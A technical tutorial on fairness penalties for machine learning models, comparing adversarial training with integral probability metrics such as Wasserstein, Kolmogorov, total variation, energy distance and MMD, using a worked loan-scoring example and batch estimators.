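# Integral probability metrics as fairness penalties: matching group distributions without adversarial training

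## The task, and the adversarial method it replaces

Group fairness is the study of whether machine learning models treat demographic groups alike on average. Banks, employers and colleges use models to score people from their records, and a model trained on past decisions can reproduce the disparities in them. One remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss that grows as the distributions of the model's outputs, or of its internal representations, diverge between two groups. Developers often compute this penalty with adversarial training, in which a second network tries to guess each person's group. An integral probability metric, a kind of distance between probability distributions, can replace the second network. Only some of these metrics have a closed form, meaning that a formula or a sort gives the distance directly from a batch of data. The others still need an inner search for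 a maximum, which makes them similar to adversarial training.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants between 0 and 1 and lends to everyone who scores at least 0.5. The sensitive attribute, $S$, is the group membership that outcomes should not depend on, such as sex or race, coded here as 0 or 1. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires predictions to have the same distribution in both groups. The demographic parity gap is the absolute difference between the groups' rates of positive decisions at a stated threshold. If the bank lends to 60% of group 0 and 45% of group 1, the gap is 0.15. The mean score gap is the absolute difference between the groups' average scores, before any threshold is applied.

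These two numbers can disagree badly. Suppose everyone in group 0 scores 0.55, while half of group 1 scores 0.9 and the other half 0.2. Both averages are 0.55, so the mean score gap is zero, yet the bank lends to all of group 0 and only half of group 1. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric*, write both measures as one formula:

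$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(g(X,S)) \mid S=0] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(g(X,S)) \mid S=1]\,\big|$$

Here $g$ is the whole model and $X$ is the rest of the applicant's record. The formula gives the parity gap if $\phi$ returns 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, and the mean score gap if $\phi$ returns the score unchanged. A reviewer who reads that a method "reduced the parity gap to 0.02" should check which $\phi$ was used.

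Regulators may use a ratio instead. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% rule requires the selection rate of every race, sex and ethnic group to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. *Metrizing Fairness* (Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn, 2022) cites this rule as demographic parity in practice. When selection rates are low, the difference between two groups can be small even though the ratio is far below 80%. For example, hiring rates of 4% and 2% differ by only 0.02, but their ratio is 50%.

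### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Dropping $S$ from the inputs does not ensure parity, because other columns carry much of the same information. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) made this point at the start of this line of work. Suppose that 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 live in a district with a good repayment record. A model that lends only to people in that district never receives $S$, but its parity gap is 0.6. Real records are usually harder to clean, because many weak proxies together can reveal $S$. According to Rychener and colleagues, the data collected about a person are typically enough to infer the attribute with high reliability.

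Researchers therefore often split the model into an encoder and a prediction head, and work on the representation $Z$ that the encoder passes to the head. The encoder turns an applicant's record into $Z$, a vector of numbers. The head turns $Z$ into a score or a decision, and someone else may train it later. Zemel and colleagues imagined an impartial party building the encoder and a vendor building the head. If $Z$ has exactly the same distribution in both groups, so does anything the vendor computes from $Z$ alone, whatever the vendor's intentions.

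The encoder may do this job better with $S$ among its inputs, because it can then shift one group's vectors onto the other's. Without $S$, it has to find features that happen to be distributed alike in both groups. Kim and colleagues allow their encoder to take $S$ as an input. But the bank then needs every applicant's group at decision time, and Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) point out in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* that obtaining it can be expensive or legally inadvisable.

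### Adversarial training, step by step

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, give the version of adversarial training that is easiest to analyse. It has an encoder, a head that predicts the label $Y$ (say, whether the applicant repays), and an adversary $v$ that receives $Z$ and guesses $S$. An optional decoder reconstructs the original record from $Z$ and $S$, which helps when nobody yet knows what the representation will be for. The combined loss is

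$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{pred}} + \beta\, L_{\text{recon}} + \gamma\, L_{\text{adv}}(v)$$

The encoder, head and decoder minimise $L$ while the adversary maximises it, and the three weights set the balance between accuracy, reconstruction and fairness. For demographic parity the adversary's term is

$$L_{\text{adv}}(v) = \mathbb{E}[1-v(Z)\mid S=0] + \mathbb{E}[v(Z)\mid S=1] - 1$$

This is the fraction of group 0 that the adversary identifies correctly, plus the same fraction for group 1, minus one. An adversary that ignores $Z$ scores 0, and one that is always right scores 1. Training then runs as follows.

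1. Draw a small batch of records (64 in their experiments) and compute $Z$ for each.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and take one gradient step that lowers $L$ in the encoder, head and decoder. This moves the encoder towards representations on which the current adversary does badly.
3. Hold those parts fixed and take one gradient step that raises $L$ in the adversary.
4. Repeat. Madras and colleagues ran 1,000 passes through the data.
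5. Freeze the encoder, throw the rest away, train a new head on $Z$ with no fairness term, and measure its accuracy and parity gap on fresh data.

Gradient steps need smooth functions, so in practice the adversary outputs a number between 0 and 1 instead of a hard guess.

The attraction of this particular loss is that it bounds the parity gap. Take any head $f$ that makes yes-or-no decisions from $Z$, and suppose it approves group 0 more often. Now turn it into an adversary by guessing the opposite of its decision, $v = 1-f$. Substituting into the loss gives

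$$L_{\text{adv}}(1-f) = \mathbb{E}[f(Z)\mid S=0] + \mathbb{E}[1-f(Z)\mid S=1] - 1 = \mathbb{E}[f(Z)\mid S=0] - \mathbb{E}[f(Z)\mid S=1]$$

and the right-hand side is the parity gap of $f$. (If $f$ approves group 1 more often, $v=f$ does the same job.) An optimal adversary $v^*$ does at least as well as this home-made one, so $L_{\text{adv}}(v^*)$ is at least as large as the gap. Nothing here depends on which $f$ we picked. The bound covers every head that anyone could train on $Z$, including one that a vendor builds in order to discriminate.

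### When the adversary is not optimal

The bound requires $v^*$, which training doesn't produce. Any weaker adversary has a smaller $L_{\text{adv}}$, so the value in the training log is only a lower bound on the true maximum, and the developer needs an upper bound. A logged value of 0.05 is equally compatible with a true maximum of 0.05 or 0.40, and in the second case some head on $Z$ has a parity gap of 0.40. Using information theory, Moyer and colleagues also conclude that the adversarial procedure, which aims to reduce the mutual information between $Z$ and $S$, gives no upper bound on how much remains.

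In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) call it "unrealistic" to expect the adversary to reach a global optimum in the inner loop, so they alternate single steps as a heuristic. Kim and colleagues describe a common shortcut of taking a few ascent steps per update, such as five, because solving the inner problem properly takes too long. Edwards and Storkey also warn that the encoder gets weak gradients if the adversary is too competent and uninformative ones if it is not competent enough. They tried skipping the adversary's updates once its accuracy passed a threshold such as 90%, and sometimes got better results. Skipping updates is the wrong direction for the bound, however, and Moyer and colleagues suggest overtraining the adversary instead.

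*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) measures how much information about a sensitive attribute remains after adversarial training. The task was to predict the sentiment of a text, with race as the sensitive attribute. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, no better than chance, but a new attacker with the same architecture, trained on the same dataset, reached 56.0%. With groups of equal size, 56% accuracy makes $L_{\text{adv}}$ equal to 0.12, so a decision rule that copied the attacker's guesses would have a parity gap of 0.12.

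A poor choice of loss can also weaken the adversary. Edwards and Storkey trained theirs with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, and Madras and colleagues use a one-bit example to show how this can fail when one group is small. Group 0 makes up 95% of people, and $Z$ equals 1 for about 3% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. Group 0 is the majority even among people with $Z=1$, so an adversary trained on cross-entropy ends up guessing group 0 for everybody, which does not separate the groups at all. Yet a bank that lent only to people with $Z=1$ would have a parity gap of 0.37. $L_{\text{adv}}$ measures this gap because it averages within each group before comparing the groups.

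### Putting a distance in the adversary's place

The adversary's loss simplifies to $\mathbb{E}[v(Z)\mid S=1]-\mathbb{E}[v(Z)\mid S=0]$. The adversary is looking for the function whose average differs most between the groups. An integral probability metric (IPM) is the same search with the choice of allowed functions left open:

$$d_{\mathcal V}(P_0,P_1) = \sup_{v\in\mathcal V}\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[v(Z)] - \mathbb{E}_{P_1}[v(Z)]\,\big|$$

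$P_0$ and $P_1$ are the distributions of $Z$ in the two groups, and "sup" stands for the largest value the expression can reach or approach. $\mathcal V$ is the discriminator class, the set of functions we call discriminators. If $\mathcal V$ contains every function that takes only the values 0 and 1, the result is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. An optimal adversary in the scheme of Madras and colleagues computes this same distance. Other classes give other distances, such as the Wasserstein distance and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

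The penalised objective, in the form Kim and colleagues use, is

$$\min_{h,f}\; L_{\text{pred}}(f\circ h) + \lambda\, d_{\mathcal V}(P_0^h,P_1^h)$$

where $h$ is the encoder, $f$ the head, and $P_s^h$ the distribution that the encoder produces for group $s$. The penalty weight $\lambda$ trades accuracy against parity. At $\lambda=0$ the developer gets the ordinary model. The distance on its own would be happy with an encoder that maps everyone to the same vector, which has distance zero and no use, so the prediction loss has to stay in the objective. Rychener and colleagues apply a penalty of this type to the model's scores instead of a hidden layer.

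The objective still contains a maximisation, the "sup", and whether we can remove it depends on $\mathcal V$. Suppose $\mathcal V$ contains the linear functions $a\cdot z$, where $a$ is a vector of length at most 1. The difference in averages is largest when $a$ points along the line between the two group means, so the distance between the groups is the length of that line. This distance has a closed form, meaning that we can calculate it directly from the two means without a search. MMD also has a closed form, but for much richer classes of functions, which it defines using a kernel, a function that scores how similar two points are.

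Other IPMs still require a search for the maximising function, although sorting is enough to compute the Wasserstein distance for single scores. For vectors, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ReLU integral probability metric and its applications*, describe using a neural network to approximate that function, and they consider its architecture hard to choose and its optimisation unstable. Their own metric, like the one Kim and colleagues propose, uses a single neuron as the discriminator but still requires maximising over that neuron's parameters. Kim and colleagues call their method "a new adversarial training scheme". Some penalties outside the IPM family also require a search. Zhong and Tandon (2023), in *Learning Fair Classifiers via Min-Max F-divergence Regularization*, penalise F-divergences, a different family of measures that overlaps with IPMs only at total variation. One of their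 estimators is a second network that yields only a lower bound on the divergence, so, like an undertrained adversary, it can understate the difference between groups.

A closed form guarantees that the penalty on a given batch is the true maximum over $\mathcal V$, but it does not enlarge $\mathcal V$. The linear class gives a distance of zero for the bank whose group averages were both 0.55, even though the parity gap was 0.5. The adversarial bound covered every yes-or-no head because total variation allows every 0-or-1 function. But the direct bound from a smaller class covers only the heads whose decisions or scores belong to that class.

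Penalties without an adversary came first. Zemel and colleagues assigned each person to a set of prototypes probabilistically and penalised the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' average assignments. That sum is twice the total variation distance between the groups' distributions over prototypes, and it can be computed directly from the data. In late 2015, *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) added an MMD penalty between the groups' representations. Around the same time, Edwards and Storkey introduced an adversary, borrowed from domain adaptation, where it is used to hide which dataset an example came from. They knew of the MMD penalty and wrote that it was not yet clear when to prefer it. Three years later, Madras and colleagues were still asking for a careful comparison.

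An early comparison by Moyer and colleagues gives little reason to think that dropping the adversary is enough to remove sensitive information from a representation. They used the Adult dataset of 45,222 US census records, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and measured how accurately an adversary could recover gender from each method's representation. Always guessing the majority gender would be right 67.5% of the time. The adversary reached 88.8% on an earlier adversarial method and 88.2% on the variational fair autoencoder with its MMD penalty. A prediction head that copied the adversary's guesses at 88.2% accuracy would have a parity gap of at least 0.63. Moyer and colleagues' own method, which penalises a bound on mutual information, reduced the adversary's accuracy to 77.6%. The comparison covers only one dataset and comes from researchers proposing a rival method, but a much larger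 study had similar results. After 225,000 model fits, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) concluded in *10 Years of Fair Representations* that methods with deterministic encoders and unrounded outputs have serious trouble removing sensitive information, even when they seem fair at first glance.

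## Choosing the distance: total variation, Wasserstein, MMD and others

Choosing a distance means choosing a discriminator class. If the class is too small, the penalty misses differences that matter to applicants, but if it is too large, the distance between two batches is high even when both come from the same group.

The measured difference between two groups depends heavily on the choice of distance. For example, a bank's model might give four loan applicants in group 0 the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and four in group 1 the scores 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Each score in group 1 is 0.1 higher than the corresponding score in group 0. If the bank lends at 0.5 or above, it approves two applicants in group 0 and three in group 1, a parity gap of 0.25. The standard distances between these two sets of scores range from 0.05 to 1.

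### Distances between scores

Most of the distances between distributions of a single score can be computed from the cumulative distribution function $F_s(t)$, the share of group $s$ with a score of at most $t$. The share above $t$ is $1-F_s(t)$, so $|F_0(t)-F_1(t)|$ is the parity gap when a bank lends to everyone who scores above $t$. For the eight applicants, this gap is 0.25 when $t$ lies between 0.2 and 0.3, between 0.4 and 0.5, between 0.6 and 0.7, or between 0.8 and 0.9, and zero elsewhere.

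The simplest distance is the difference of means, which for single scores is the mean score gap. Its discriminators are the linear functions, and for the eight applicants it is $|0.5-0.6|=0.1$. In terms of thresholds,

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[Z]-\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[Z]\,\big| = \left|\int \big(F_0(t)-F_1(t)\big)\,dt\right|$$

The absolute value is outside the integral, so a gap in favour of group 0 at one threshold can cancel a gap in favour of group 1 at another. This happened at the earlier bank, where both groups averaged 0.55. The gaps cancelled because group 0 was ahead by 0.5 at every threshold from 0.2 to 0.55 and behind by 0.5 over an equally long range, from 0.55 to 0.9.

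The Kolmogorov distance is the largest gap at any threshold:

$$d_K(P_0,P_1)=\sup_t |F_0(t)-F_1(t)|$$

The discriminators of the Kolmogorov distance are the step functions that return 1 up to some $t$ and 0 beyond it. The distance is 0.25 for the eight applicants and can be computed by sorting the scores. It is a sensible measure to report when nobody knows which threshold the bank will use. It is a poor training penalty because it depends only on the order of the scores. Lowering every score in group 1 by 0.09, to 0.21, 0.41, 0.61 and 0.81, makes the groups almost coincide, but the order doesn't change and the distance is still 0.25. Because small changes to the scores leave the distance unchanged, its gradient is zero and can't guide training. Rychener and colleagues use it to measure unfairness on test data and train with a different distance.

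The Wasserstein distance, $W_1$, allows every discriminator whose slope is at most 1 in absolute value. To find the maximum on a line, take such a function $v$ and integrate by parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[v]-\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[v] = -\int v'(t)\,\big(F_0(t)-F_1(t)\big)\,dt$$

Since $v'(t)$ lies between $-1$ and 1, the right-hand side cannot exceed the integral of $|F_0(t)-F_1(t)|$. We can also reach that value, by giving $v$ a slope of $-1$ wherever $F_0$ is above $F_1$ and a slope of $+1$ wherever it is below. Hence

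$$W_1(P_0,P_1)=\int |F_0(t)-F_1(t)|\,dt$$

which is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. In the example, the curves are 0.25 apart over four intervals of length 0.1, so the area is $4\times 0.25\times 0.1=0.1$.

For scores between 0 and 1, the area is the average parity gap over all thresholds. $W_1$ equals the difference of means here only because group 1's selection rate is at least as high as the other group's at every threshold. At the bank with equal means, the gaps cancelled in the difference of means, but $W_1$ is 0.35.

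$W_1$ is also the least average distance that mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other. On a line, we can achieve this minimum without any paths crossing, so with groups of equal size we can sort both sets of scores and pair them in order: 0.2 with 0.3, 0.4 with 0.5, and so on. Each pair is 0.1 apart. If the groups differ in size, we can't pair the scores one to one, but the area formula still holds.

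Squaring the gap before integrating gives the squared $L^2$ distance between the distribution functions:

$$d_2^2(P_0,P_1)=\int \big(F_0(t)-F_1(t)\big)^2\,dt$$

For the eight applicants, the squared $L^2$ distance is $4\times 0.0625\times 0.1=0.025$. A constant gap of 0.1 at every threshold would have the same $W_1$ but a squared $L^2$ distance of only 0.01, so the squared $L^2$ penalty is heavier for disparities concentrated at a few thresholds. The gradient of $W_1$ with respect to an applicant's score has the same size whether the gap around that score is large or small, while the gradient of the squared $L^2$ distance grows with the gap.

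Twice the squared $L^2$ distance is the energy distance, which also has a form that needs no distribution functions:

$$\mathcal{E}(P_0,P_1)=2\,\mathbb{E}|Z-W|-\mathbb{E}|Z-Z'|-\mathbb{E}|W-W'|$$

Here $Z$ and $Z'$ are independent draws from group 0, and $W$ and $W'$ from group 1. Two applicants from different groups are 0.275 apart on average, and two draws from the same group are 0.25 apart on average (including draws that pick the same person twice). The energy distance is therefore $0.55-0.25-0.25=0.05$, which is twice 0.025, as it should be.

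$W_1$, $L^2$ and Kolmogorov are the $L^p$ distances between distribution functions with $p$ equal to 1, 2 and infinity. As $p$ grows, the discriminators may rise more steeply over a short stretch. For $W_1$, the slope can never exceed 1. For $L^2$, the squared slope must integrate to at most 1, so the slope itself can exceed 1 in places. For the Kolmogorov distance, the discriminators become step functions.

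Strictly, the IPMs here are the unsquared $L^2$ distance (0.158 in the example) and the square root of the energy distance (0.224). Training losses generally use the squares. A squared distance of 0.025 for one model and a $W_1$ of 0.1 for another are in different units, so they don't show that the first model is fairer.

### Total variation

Total variation has by far the largest class: every function with values between 0 and 1. A function that takes only the values 0 and 1 always does as well as any other, so the distance comes down to events:

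$$d_{TV}(P_0,P_1)=\sup_B |P_0(B)-P_1(B)| = \tfrac12\sum_z |p_0(z)-p_1(z)|$$

where $p_s(z)$ is the probability of the value $z$ in group $s$. For continuous quantities, densities and an integral replace the probabilities and the sum.

On this convention the distance lies between 0 and 1, but not every source follows it. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, use functions with values between $-1$ and 1, which doubles the distance. Rychener and colleagues define the distance through events, as above, but their table of discriminator classes lists the functions between $-1$ and 1, which would double it. A reported value of 1.4 must use the doubled convention, but a value of 0.3 could mean that the best rule for separating the groups has a parity gap of either 0.30 or 0.15.

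For the eight applicants, total variation is 1, its maximum. The event "the score is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8" covers everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1. Such an event exists for any two batches that share no values, and batches of a continuous quantity almost never share any. So two batches drawn from the *same* group would also be at distance 1.

This makes total variation between raw samples useless as a training signal. After the shift that brought group 1's scores down to 0.21, 0.41, 0.61 and 0.81, $W_1$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, but total variation stays at 1 and would drop only if some scores coincided exactly. Sriperumbudur and colleagues point out that a sample from a continuous distribution stays at the maximum distance from that distribution however large the sample is, because the sampled points have all of the sample's mass and none of the distribution's. They also cite Devroye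 and Györfi's result that, for any method of estimating a distribution from data, there is some distribution on which the total variation error always stays above one quarter.

An adversary with unlimited capacity would have the same trouble on a finite dataset, since it could memorise which vectors belong to which group. Adversarial training gets useful gradients in practice because real networks search a smaller class of smoother functions than the theory assumes.

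Total variation is usable when the quantity is discrete. For yes-or-no decisions, it equals the parity gap, which is 0.25 at the threshold of 0.5. For a model that sorts applicants into five risk grades, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' grade frequencies. Zemel and colleagues' penalty on prototypes works because there are finitely many prototypes and people belong to them with probabilities, so the penalty changes smoothly with the encoder.

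Binning turns a continuous score into a discrete one, but the total variation then depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins of width 0.1, each including its lower edge, no bin holds applicants from both groups, and total variation is still 1. With four bins of width 0.25, it is 0.25. With five bins of width 0.2, every occupied bin holds exactly one applicant from each group, and the distance is zero. The eight applicants are the same in all three cases, so a reported total variation can't be interpreted without knowing the bins. Hard bins also don't fix the gradient problem, because moving a score within its bin doesn't change the distance.

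Smoothing avoids the hard edges of the bins. If we replace each score with a bell curve of standard deviation 0.1 and compare the resulting densities, total variation is about 0.13, and it falls steadily as the groups move together. The width of the curve is a choice to report, as the bins were. The integral is easy to compute numerically for a single score, but not for a representation with dozens of coordinates.

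### Wasserstein distance between vectors

A penalty on the representation has to compare vectors, but the area formula for $W_1$ works only in one dimension, where we can choose the discriminator's slope at each point separately. In two or more dimensions, the slopes in different directions have to come from a single function, so a choice at one point restricts the choices elsewhere. Sorting also fails, because vectors have no natural order and the best match for one vector depends on how we match the others.

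What remains is an optimisation problem. Sriperumbudur and colleagues write it as a linear program, a maximisation with a linear objective and linear constraints. Give each vector $z_i$ in the batch a number $a_i$, the value of the discriminator there, and solve

$$\max_{a}\;\Big(\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\in \text{group }0} a_i-\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\in\text{group }1} a_i\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |a_i-a_j|\le \|z_i-z_j\|\ \text{ for all } i,j$$

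where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of people from each group in the batch. A batch of 64 has 64 unknowns and 2,016 pairs to constrain, and the program has to run again at every training step. It does return the exact maximum, so it is free of the problem of the half-trained adversary, but it is a search and not a formula.

Computing $W_1$ for each coordinate and adding the results gives the correct distance if the coordinates are independent within each group and we measure distance by summing the absolute differences between coordinates. Encoders don't guarantee that independence. Suppose half of group 0 has the representation (0,0) and half has (1,1), while half of group 1 has (0,1) and half has (1,0). Each coordinate has the same distribution in both groups, so the sum is zero. The true $W_1$ is 1, and a head that approves loans for people whose two coordinates are equal would approve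 everyone in group 0 and no one in group 1.

The Dudley metric bounds both the size and the slope of the discriminators, and computing it also requires a linear program. Park and colleagues favour the Hölder class, which uses an adjustable smoothness setting to limit how rough the discriminators can be. In practice, this class requires a neural network to approximate the discriminators, which brings back the inner search.

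### MMD and its closed form

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids searching for the best discriminator by using a class of functions in which we can write it down explicitly. The class is built from a kernel $k(z,z')$, which scores the similarity of two points. Fixing one argument gives a function of the other, $k(z,\cdot)$, which for many common kernels is a bump around $z$. The kernel's function space $\mathcal H$ consists of weighted sums of these functions, $f=\sum_i\alpha_i k(z_i,\cdot)$, and their limits. Its inner product is defined by $\langle k(z,\cdot),k(z',\cdot)\rangle = k(z,z')$. MMD's discriminators are the functions in the unit ball of $\mathcal H$, where $\|f\|\le 1$.

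The derivation needs two steps before the maximisation. The first is the reproducing property, which turns the value of a function at a point into an inner product:

$$f(z)=\langle f,\,k(z,\cdot)\rangle$$

Averaging both sides over a distribution $P$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[f(Z)]=\langle f,\mu_P\rangle,\qquad \mu_P=\mathbb{E}_{P}[k(Z,\cdot)]$$

where $\mu_P$ is the mean embedding of $P$, the average of all its kernel functions. According to *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025), this is legitimate whenever the average of $\sqrt{k(Z,Z)}$ is finite, and every bounded kernel meets that condition.

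Now the quantity to maximise is an inner product with a fixed element. Writing $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ for the embeddings of the two groups,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[f]=\langle f,\mu_0-\mu_1\rangle\;\le\;\|f\|\,\|\mu_0-\mu_1\|\;\le\;\|\mu_0-\mu_1\|$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz and the second uses $\|f\|\le 1$. Both become equalities when $f$ points in the direction of $\mu_0-\mu_1$ and has length 1, so the maximum is $\|\mu_0-\mu_1\|$. Squaring it and multiplying out the inner product gives the closed form:

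$$\text{MMD}^2(P_0,P_1)=\mathbb{E}[k(Z,Z')]+\mathbb{E}[k(W,W')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(Z,W)]$$

This expression is the average similarity within group 0, plus the average similarity within group 1, minus twice the average similarity between the groups. Park and colleagues give it as the formula for MMD, but it is MMD squared, so a reader who copies it should take the square root before comparing it with other distances.

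Up to scale, the value of MMD's maximising function at $z$ is the average similarity of $z$ to group 0 minus its average similarity to group 1. Sriperumbudur and colleagues note that guessing someone's group from the sign of this function is an established method, the Parzen window classifier. The function therefore acts as an adversary that needs no training.

The eight applicants make the formula easy to check by hand with a very simple kernel, the smaller of the two scores, $k(z,z')=\min(z,z')$. The average over all pairs within group 0 is 0.375, within group 1 it is 0.475, and between the groups it is 0.4125. So

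$$\text{MMD}^2=0.375+0.475-2\times 0.4125=0.025$$

This is the squared $L^2$ distance again. The kernel belongs to a family that Rychener and colleagues call distance-induced:

$$k(z,z')=\tfrac12\big(\|z-z_0\|+\|z'-z_0\|-\|z-z'\|\big)$$

Setting the reference point $z_0$ to zero gives the kernel $\min(z,z')$ for non-negative scores. The energy distance is twice the squared MMD for any kernel in this family, with any reference point and any number of coordinates in $z$. It therefore keeps its closed form for vectors, which $W_1$ does not, and it has no bandwidth to set.

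Other kernels give quite different distances. The linear kernel $k(z,z')=z\cdot z'$ gives the difference of means again, so it misses the same differences between groups. The Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|z-z'\|^2/2\tau^2)$, treats points as similar when they are within about one bandwidth $\tau$ of each other. With $\tau=0.2$, the squared MMD between the two groups of the eight applicants is 0.034, so the MMD is 0.18.

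Rychener and colleagues state that all the distances in their table are zero only at perfect parity. For MMD, this is true only if the kernel is characteristic, which means that two different distributions never share a mean embedding (*Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, 2026). The Gaussian kernel is characteristic but the linear kernel is not, so a paper that reports "an MMD penalty" without naming the kernel may have matched only the group averages.

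Even with a characteristic kernel, a small MMD does not guarantee that two distributions are close. Park and colleagues consider the Gaussian kernel's function class too small, since it contains only infinitely differentiable functions, and Wasserstein's too large. They were proposing an alternative to both, but a calculation by Sriperumbudur and colleagues also shows how much a Gaussian MMD can understate a difference. They compare two normal distributions whose means differ by 1 in every coordinate, with a variance of 2 and a bandwidth of 1. Their formula gives an MMD of 0.29 with one coordinate and 0.0004 with twenty, even though total variation rises from 0.28 to 0.89 as the groups become easier to tell apart. With twenty coordinates, nearly all pairs of points are far apart compared with the bandwidth, so the average similarities within each group and between the groups are all close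 to zero.

MMD needs much less data to estimate than $W_1$. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove an error bound for $W_1$ that shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$ for bounded representations in more than two dimensions, where $n$ is the sample size and $d$ the number of dimensions. The bound for MMD with a bounded kernel shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. With 16 dimensions, halving the bound takes about 65,000 times as many people for $W_1$, compared with four times as many for MMD.

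### Discriminators as utility functions

Rychener and colleagues interpret each discriminator $v$ in these classes as a utility function, so that $v(z)$ is how much a person values receiving the score $z$. Someone judging the model before birth, without knowing their own record, group or tastes, might call it fair to within $\varepsilon$ if their expected utility would differ by at most $\varepsilon$ between the two groups, whichever utility function in the class turned out to be theirs. This condition holds exactly when the IPM is at most $\varepsilon$.

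For the eight applicants, $W_1$ is 0.1, so anyone who values each extra 0.01 of score at no more than 0.01 would gain at most 0.1, on average, from being born into group 1. The Kolmogorov distance covers people who care only about clearing some fixed bar. At the bar where the groups differ most, their chances of clearing it differ by 0.25. Total variation covers all preferences that assign scores values between 0 and 1, including those of someone who is delighted with a score of 0.40 and indifferent to 0.41. Nobody has such preferences, which is another reason we learn little about the applicants from a total variation of 1.

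The interpretation is looser for other classes. The unit ball of a Gaussian kernel is hard to describe in terms of what people want, and even the class for $W_1$ includes the preferences of people who would rather have a lower score. Still, the interpretation suggests asking what the score will be used for.

Rychener and colleagues conclude that "there is no objective reason for preferring the Kolmogorov metric" on conceptual grounds. This conclusion is reasonable when the score is itself what people receive, as with a salary or a credit limit. It is less convincing when a bank lends only to applicants who score above a cut-off, because an applicant's utility is then a step function of the score, and the function class for $W_1$ contains no step functions. After group 1's scores shift to 0.21, 0.41, 0.61 and 0.81, $W_1$ is only 0.01, yet a bank that lends at 0.61 or above approves a quarter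 of group 0 and half of group 1.

For a penalty on scores, $W_1$ and the energy distance are the sensible defaults, with the Kolmogorov distance reported alongside them if the scores will be thresholded. For a penalty on a representation, the practical choice is between the energy distance and MMD with a characteristic kernel. The energy distance is easier to start with because it has no bandwidth to tune.

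| Distance | Discriminators | Closed form from a batch | Value for the eight applicants | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Linear functions with a weight vector of length at most 1 | Yes, in any dimension | 0.1 | As a cheap baseline; it misses every difference that leaves the means equal |
| Kolmogorov | Steps at a single threshold | Yes, by sorting; single scores only | 0.25 | For reporting the worst parity gap over all thresholds, not for training |
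| Total variation | All functions with values between 0 and 1 | Yes for discrete outputs; uninformative on raw continuous samples | 1 (0.25 for decisions at 0.5) | For decisions, grades or soft assignments to a few categories |
| Wasserstein ($W_1$) | Functions with slope at most 1 | Yes for single scores, by sorting; a linear program for vectors | 0.1 | For penalising scores when the size of the difference matters |
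| Energy distance | For its square root, on single scores: functions whose squared slope integrates to at most 2 | Yes, in any dimension | 0.05 | For scores or representations, when there is no good basis for choosing a bandwidth |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | Functions with norm at most 1 in the kernel's space | Yes, in any dimension | 0.18 at bandwidth 0.2 (squared: 0.034) | For representations, when there is time to tune the bandwidth |

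## Computing the penalty on a batch

The distances compare two whole distributions, but a training step has only the people in the current batch. The penalty is therefore an estimate, and with small batches or a small minority it can be far enough from the true value to change what the model learns. One step goes as follows:

```
draw a batch of records x, with labels y and groups s
z  = encoder(x)              # or the model's scores
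z0 = the rows of z with s = 0
z1 = the rows of z with s = 1
loss = prediction_loss(head(z), y) + lambda * distance(z0, z1)
differentiate the loss, then update encoder and head together
```

Automatic differentiation handles the last line, since a closed-form distance is just a formula in `z`. Most of the difficulty is in computing `distance`.

### Two estimators of squared MMD

The obvious estimator treats the batch as if it were the whole population. Write $z_i$ for the $n_0$ members of group 0 and $w_j$ for the $n_1$ members of group 1:

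$$\widehat{M}_V=\frac{1}{n_0^2}\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,z_j)+\frac{1}{n_1^2}\sum_{i,j}k(w_i,w_j)-\frac{2}{n_0n_1}\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,w_j)$$

Statisticians call this the V-statistic. It is biased, because the two within-group sums include each person's similarity to themselves, which is always 1 for a Gaussian kernel. The U-statistic leaves those pairs out and is unbiased:

$$\widehat{M}_U=\frac{1}{n_0(n_0-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(z_i,z_j)+\frac{1}{n_1(n_1-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(w_i,w_j)-\frac{2}{n_0n_1}\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,w_j)$$

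*Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) illustrates the same bias with the sample variance, which is too small on average if we divide by $n$ instead of $n-1$.

Take the eight applicants again, with scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 in group 0 and 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 in group 1, and a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 0.2. The average similarity between the groups is 0.496. Within each group it is 0.513 with the self-pairs and 0.350 without them. So

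$$\widehat{M}_V=0.513+0.513-2\times0.496\approx0.034,\qquad \widehat{M}_U=0.350+0.350-2\times0.496\approx-0.29$$

An unbiased estimate of a squared distance can be negative, even though the distance itself cannot. When the groups have the same distribution, the true value is zero, so the estimates must average zero over many batches, and if some are positive, others must be negative. The estimate is negative here because the two groups' scores alternate, so every applicant's nearest neighbour is in the other group and the similarity between groups exceeds the similarity within them.

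A developer who finds negative penalties in the training log should not clip them at zero, because clipping would push the average back up and remove the gradient from those batches.

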